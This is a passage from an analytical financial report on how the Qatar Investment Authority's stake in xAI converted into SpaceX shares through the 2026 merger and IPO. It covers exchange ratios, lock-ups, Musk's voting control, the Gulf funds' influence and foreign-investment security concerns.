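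Influence in Washington is a more plausible motive for Qatar's wider investment program than for its xAI stake. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organization, has argued that the Gulf's eagerness to build AI infrastructure gives the US "an external accelerator". A country that helps in this way might reasonably hope for goodwill in return, and Qatar made its $500 billion pledge during the US president's visit to the region. If QIA spent its usual $100 million on Series E shares, that was 0.02% of the pledge. QIA's data center venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, announced the same month as the reported xAI raise, involved about $1 billion of new equity.

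## From xAI shares to SpaceX shares in 2026

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, less than a month after xAI announced its Series E. It paid in SpaceX shares, much as xAI had used its own shares to buy X ten months earlier. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. An investor with 1% of xAI therefore ended up with about 0.2% of SpaceX, worth the same $2.5 billion on paper.

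### How the shares converted

xAI's owners reportedly received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. In May, SpaceX split its stock five for one, which multiplied everyone's share count by five and left their percentages alone. Each old xAI share therefore corresponds to 0.7165 of a SpaceX share today.

Tesla's investment provides a check on the 0.1433 exchange ratio. Its $2 billion purchase of Series E stock was still waiting for regulatory approval when the merger closed. Tesla's right to buy xAI shares became a right to buy SpaceX shares, according to Phillips in *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Just Got Folded Into SpaceX*, and SpaceX issued about 3.8 million of them on March 12. After the five-for-one split, Tesla owned 18,990,195. At the Series E price of $75.46, $2 billion would have bought about 26.5 million xAI shares. Multiplying the unrounded number by 0.1433, rounding to a whole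 share and multiplying by five gives exactly the number Tesla owned after the split.

SpaceX later sold shares to the public at $135 each, a price that valued Tesla's holding at $2.56 billion, a gain of 28%. These figures are for Tesla, not QIA, but they show the terms on which Series E shares converted into SpaceX stock. Tesla does not seem to have had a special price, since every Series E share that xAI had issued by the end of 2025 also cost $75.46. Nothing public suggests that other holders converted at a different ratio.

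The merger itself gave Series E investors no profit. SpaceX told shareholders in May that the split had changed the fair market value of a share from $526.59 to about $105.32, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Holders Sign Off on 5-for-1 Stock Split Ahead of IPO* (2026). At $526.59, 0.1433 of a SpaceX share is worth $75.46, the same price those investors had paid. The increase from the $230 billion valuation expected in the Series E to $250 billion in the merger therefore probably came from a higher share count rather than a higher share price.

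QIA's older xAI shares had gained far more by then, but they lost the priority that preferred stock has over common stock if a company collapses. Tesla was due preferred stock in xAI but received common stock in SpaceX, and SpaceX's own preferred shares converted to common stock when it listed. Former xAI investors now rank equally with people who bought SpaceX shares through a broker.

### The listing and QIA's new shares

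SpaceX's shares began trading on Nasdaq on June 12. The company sold 638,888,888 shares in its initial public offering, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and raised about $86 billion, the most any company had raised in a listing.

QIA seems to have bought shares in the SpaceX IPO. Two days before the listing, Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026) reported that the Saudi and Kuwaiti sovereign wealth funds had each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares, and that QIA was "likely to make a significant commitment". Afterwards the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the order book, reported that all three funds had received allocations (shares sold to them at the offer price) worth more than $1 billion each, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors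 Shape Wall Street’s Biggest-Ever IPO*. With orders of more than $250 billion, many investors got much less than they asked for.

If the report is right, this was probably QIA's largest single investment in any of these companies, and the only one since its $375 million investment in Twitter with a published estimate of its size. An allocation of $1 billion came to only 7.4 million shares, or less than 0.06% of SpaceX.

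SpaceX planned to use IPO proceeds to repay a $20 billion bridge loan it had taken out in March to deal with debt at xAI and X, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Almost a quarter of the money raised in the IPO therefore went, in effect, toward the debts of two companies that QIA had already backed.

The new shares are identical to the converted ones, but they cost much more. The table shows the value of $100 million invested at each stage, both at the offer price and on November 27, when the shares traded at $127.44 (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27*, 2026).

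| Purchase | Cost per current SpaceX share | $100 million at the offer price | $100 million on November 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Series C, December 2024 | $30.22 | $447 million | $422 million |
| xAI Series E, 2025–26 | $105.32 | $128 million | $121 million |
| SpaceX IPO, June 2026 | $135.00 | $100 million | $94 million |

In late November, QIA had a large gain on any Series C shares it still held, a moderate gain on its Series E shares, and a small loss on its IPO shares. These results could easily change, because the share price has swung widely. The shares rose nearly 20% on their first day and later fell about 9% below the offer price, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi PIF Discloses $26B Stake in SpaceX*. They had recovered to $145.23 in late October, then lost 12% in a month.

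### Kingdom's and Humain's converted stakes

Two Saudi investors have published enough to show what happened to other Gulf holdings in the merger. On the same terms as Tesla's, Humain's $3 billion of Series E stock became about 28.5 million SpaceX shares, worth $3.85 billion at the offer price. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, put the holding at up to $4 billion, which is consistent with that figure.

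Kingdom Holding valued its 0.34% stake in SpaceX at $4.47 billion at the end of March, according to Zawya. Prince Alwaleed also owns shares personally, and their combined stake was worth about $10.6 billion at the offer price, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

At $135, about $5 billion of that fortune comes from the $800 million of xAI shares Kingdom bought in the Series B and Series C. The other $5.6 billion would then have come from the Twitter stake, which counted for $1.894 billion in Musk's 2022 purchase and would have nearly tripled since. Press accounts, such as Semafor's *Gulf’s SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026), usually trace the fortune to the $300 million the prince put into Twitter in 2011.

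If Qatar Holding kept its Twitter shares and they grew at the same rate as Kingdom's, its $375 million investment, Qatar's oldest, was worth roughly $1.1 billion at the offer price. The figure would be nearer $1 billion if Kingdom also bought Series E shares, as Bloomberg's source said in September 2025. Either way, the investment had gained nothing by the time Twitter merged with xAI, and its later gain came from the businesses Musk merged Twitter into.

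### Why QIA's holding is hard to see

In its listing prospectus, SpaceX had to identify only those shareholders who were directors or executives, or who held more than 5% of a class of voting stock. For the ordinary Class A shares, 5% was worth about $47 billion at the offer price, so QIA's absence from the list reveals almost nothing about the size of its stake. Semafor noted that other Gulf investors also fell below the threshold.

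Large investment managers list their US-traded shares in quarterly 13F filings. Caixin's *主权基金集中现身SpaceX股东名单 持仓规模首次曝光* (2026) reported that, in the first filings after SpaceX's listing, Norway's sovereign wealth fund held about 7.3 million shares, or 0.05% of the company. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), which owns Humain, held over 154 million shares, worth $26.3 billion on June 30, according to Gad's *PIF holds $26.3bn stake in SpaceX as of end of June* (2026). The filings also included converted xAI stakes. Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Jumps After Multibillion-Dollar Stakes Revealed* (2026) linked Nvidia's 122.76 million SpaceX shares to its investment in xAI.

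No comparable filing by QIA for the second or third quarter has been found. The fund may still hold its shares through outside managers, whose filings would not necessarily name QIA as the owner, or through an entity that does not have to file, so the lack of a filing isn't evidence that it sold them.

PIF's filing shows why news reports are an unreliable basis for estimating QIA's total. Even if PIF got $5 billion of shares in the IPO, the top of the reported range, those and Humain's converted shares would total about 65 million, less than half of what PIF disclosed. QIA might also own more than the reports suggest, or it might have sold shares.

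Whether it was free to sell depends on how it got the shares. Shares that investors bought in the IPO could be resold immediately, unless QIA privately agreed to wait. Shares from before the listing came with a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set time. SpaceX's prospectus describes two versions for outside investors:

- Under the standard lock-up of 180 days, holders could sell in stages, starting after the second-quarter results. Once SpaceX had published its third-quarter results, all but about a sixth of these shares were free. The rest follow around December 8.
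- Under the extended lock-up, holders cannot sell any of the shares it covers until after the fourth-quarter results, and the last ones stay locked until after the results for the second quarter of 2027.

The prospectus does not specify which lock-up applies to former xAI investors such as QIA. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Alphabet's Investment in SpaceX Multiplies 100-Fold to $94 Billion* pointed out that 13F filings do not show whether a holder's shares are locked up. By late November, QIA may therefore have been free to sell most of its converted shares or none of them.

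### What a SpaceX shareholder owns

An investor who bought xAI shares to invest in an AI laboratory now mostly owns SpaceX's existing business, which launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. At the merger prices, that business made up four-fifths of the combined company's value, and xAI and X together made up the other fifth. This makes an investor like QIA less dependent on Grok, and the AI business no longer has to pay for its own growth. But QIA can no longer sell its stake in one of these businesses and keep the others.

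At its listing, SpaceX was valued at 92 times its annual revenue of $19 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Series E investors had bought in at about 72 times the AI division's revenue, which was already high. The case for the higher price depends largely on expected AI growth. The newspaper cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that SpaceX's AI revenue would grow a hundredfold, to $322 billion, by 2030. Goldman was the lead bank selling the shares, so it had a reason to be optimistic.

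QIA's converted and purchased shares would both be Class A stock, which has one vote a share. Musk owns nearly all the Class B stock, which has ten. According to the prospectus, he would hold 82.3% of the votes after the IPO, so Class A shareholders could not outvote him even together. QIA's $1 billion allocation would carry about 0.01% of the votes. Class B holders alone also elect just over half of the board, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so in practice his removal would require his own vote.

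Shareholders' other options are also limited. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must own 3% of it, alone or with others, a stake that would have cost about $50 billion at the late November price. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder must first seek support from holders of 67% of the votes, which requires asking Musk.

Large investors can have influence by other means, and Valor is the clearest example. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and Valor entities own about 500 million shares. Valor also leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under contracts worth about $20 billion. QIA has no known board seat and no publicly known lease or supply contract of this kind with SpaceX. A 2020 investors' rights agreement helps some early SpaceX shareholders sell their stock, but the prospectus does not name QIA as a party.

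### Are the Gulf funds strategic partners?

By contrast, Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper, calls the Gulf investors "the backbone" of the IPO and concludes that they have become "strategic partners with the power to impose operational conditions". It says they now demand data centers and technology in Arab countries in return for their money.

Saudi Arabia's case partly supports this claim. Humain and xAI agreed in November 2025 to jointly develop more than 500 megawatts of data center capacity and bring Grok models to the kingdom, and Humain's $3 billion investment followed. But that was a separate commercial agreement, and the newspaper cites nothing similar for Qatar. Its evidence for the United Arab Emirates includes a $15.2 billion commitment from Microsoft, which is not one of Musk's companies.

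The IPO figures don't support the claim either. If QIA, PIF and the Kuwaiti fund had each received $5 billion in shares, together they would have bought about 17% of the offering. Individual investors got about 20%, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026). The Financial Times reported that SpaceX gave sovereign funds priority over hedge funds, which suggests that Musk values them as shareholders. He had promised in 2024 to favor long-term investors, writing that "Loyalty deserves loyalty." But buyers wanted three times as many shares as SpaceX planned to sell, so SpaceX was doing the funds a favor by selling to them.

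PIF has the most at stake of the three, which looks more like a risk than a source of power. SpaceX made up 80% of PIF's US stock portfolio in the fund's latest filing, according to *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* (Ehsan, 2026).

A more modest argument is that the Gulf states need what SpaceX sells. *SpaceX IPO means more to the Gulf than you might expect* (Hancock, 2026) points out that vulnerable internet cables, as well as tankers, pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and that Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March. Starlink can keep essential services connected when cables or data centers fail, and SpaceX hopes eventually to put data centers in orbit. Qatar has good reason to care about such services, since the same war has disrupted its gas exports. But it could buy them without owning shares, and a stake of a fraction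 of a percent would not give it priority over other customers unless Musk chose to reward it.

### Security concerns in 2026

The merger turned xAI's foreign investors into shareholders in SpaceX, which builds spy satellites and launches military payloads. In 2022 the worry had been that foreign investors might get access to Twitter users' data. Inside information about SpaceX's technology could be much more sensitive.

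Three days after the merger, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about foreign money in SpaceX. The announcement of their letter, *Warren, Kim Warn That Undisclosed Investments in SpaceX by Chinese Interests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), is about Chinese investors who had reportedly bought shares in secret. It does not mention Qatar, and its only broader reference is to "other U.S. adversaries", which would not normally include an American ally that hosts a major US air base. The senators mentioned the xAI merger but not xAI's Gulf shareholders.

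SpaceX seems to have made a similar distinction between Chinese and Qatari investors. It barred investors in China and Hong Kong from the IPO, according to ProPublica, but its prospectus allowed private sales in Qatar.

ProPublica found Qatari money in SpaceX but did not trace it to QIA. In June 2026 a Delaware court unsealed a list of people and companies that had invested through Tomales Bay Capital, a firm that bought SpaceX shares and sold interests in them to others. Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, an investment firm with an office in Qatar, had put in about $48 million between 2017 and 2020. The head of Tomales Bay had told SpaceX's finance chief in an email that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family. The records don't show whether Bracket made these investments for the family or for another client, and Bracket did not respond to ProPublica's questions. AM FIG Cayman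 Limited, a separate company with an address in Doha, had invested about $10 million.

QIA invests the state's money, and nothing in ProPublica's account connects it to Bracket or AM FIG. The royal family and QIA are easy to confuse because the Amir heads both the family and the council that oversees QIA. The Bracket investments began years before xAI existed and went into SpaceX funds, whereas QIA's known route into SpaceX before the IPO was through Twitter and xAI.

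Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who had assessed the foreign stakes in Twitter in 2022, told ProPublica that the key question about the Chinese investors was whether they had received nonpublic information about SpaceX's technology or strategy. A lawyer for Tomales Bay said its investors had received only financial reports on their funds. The same question would apply to QIA. As a shareholder in a listed company, it can read SpaceX's public accounts, and there is no public evidence that it receives anything more.
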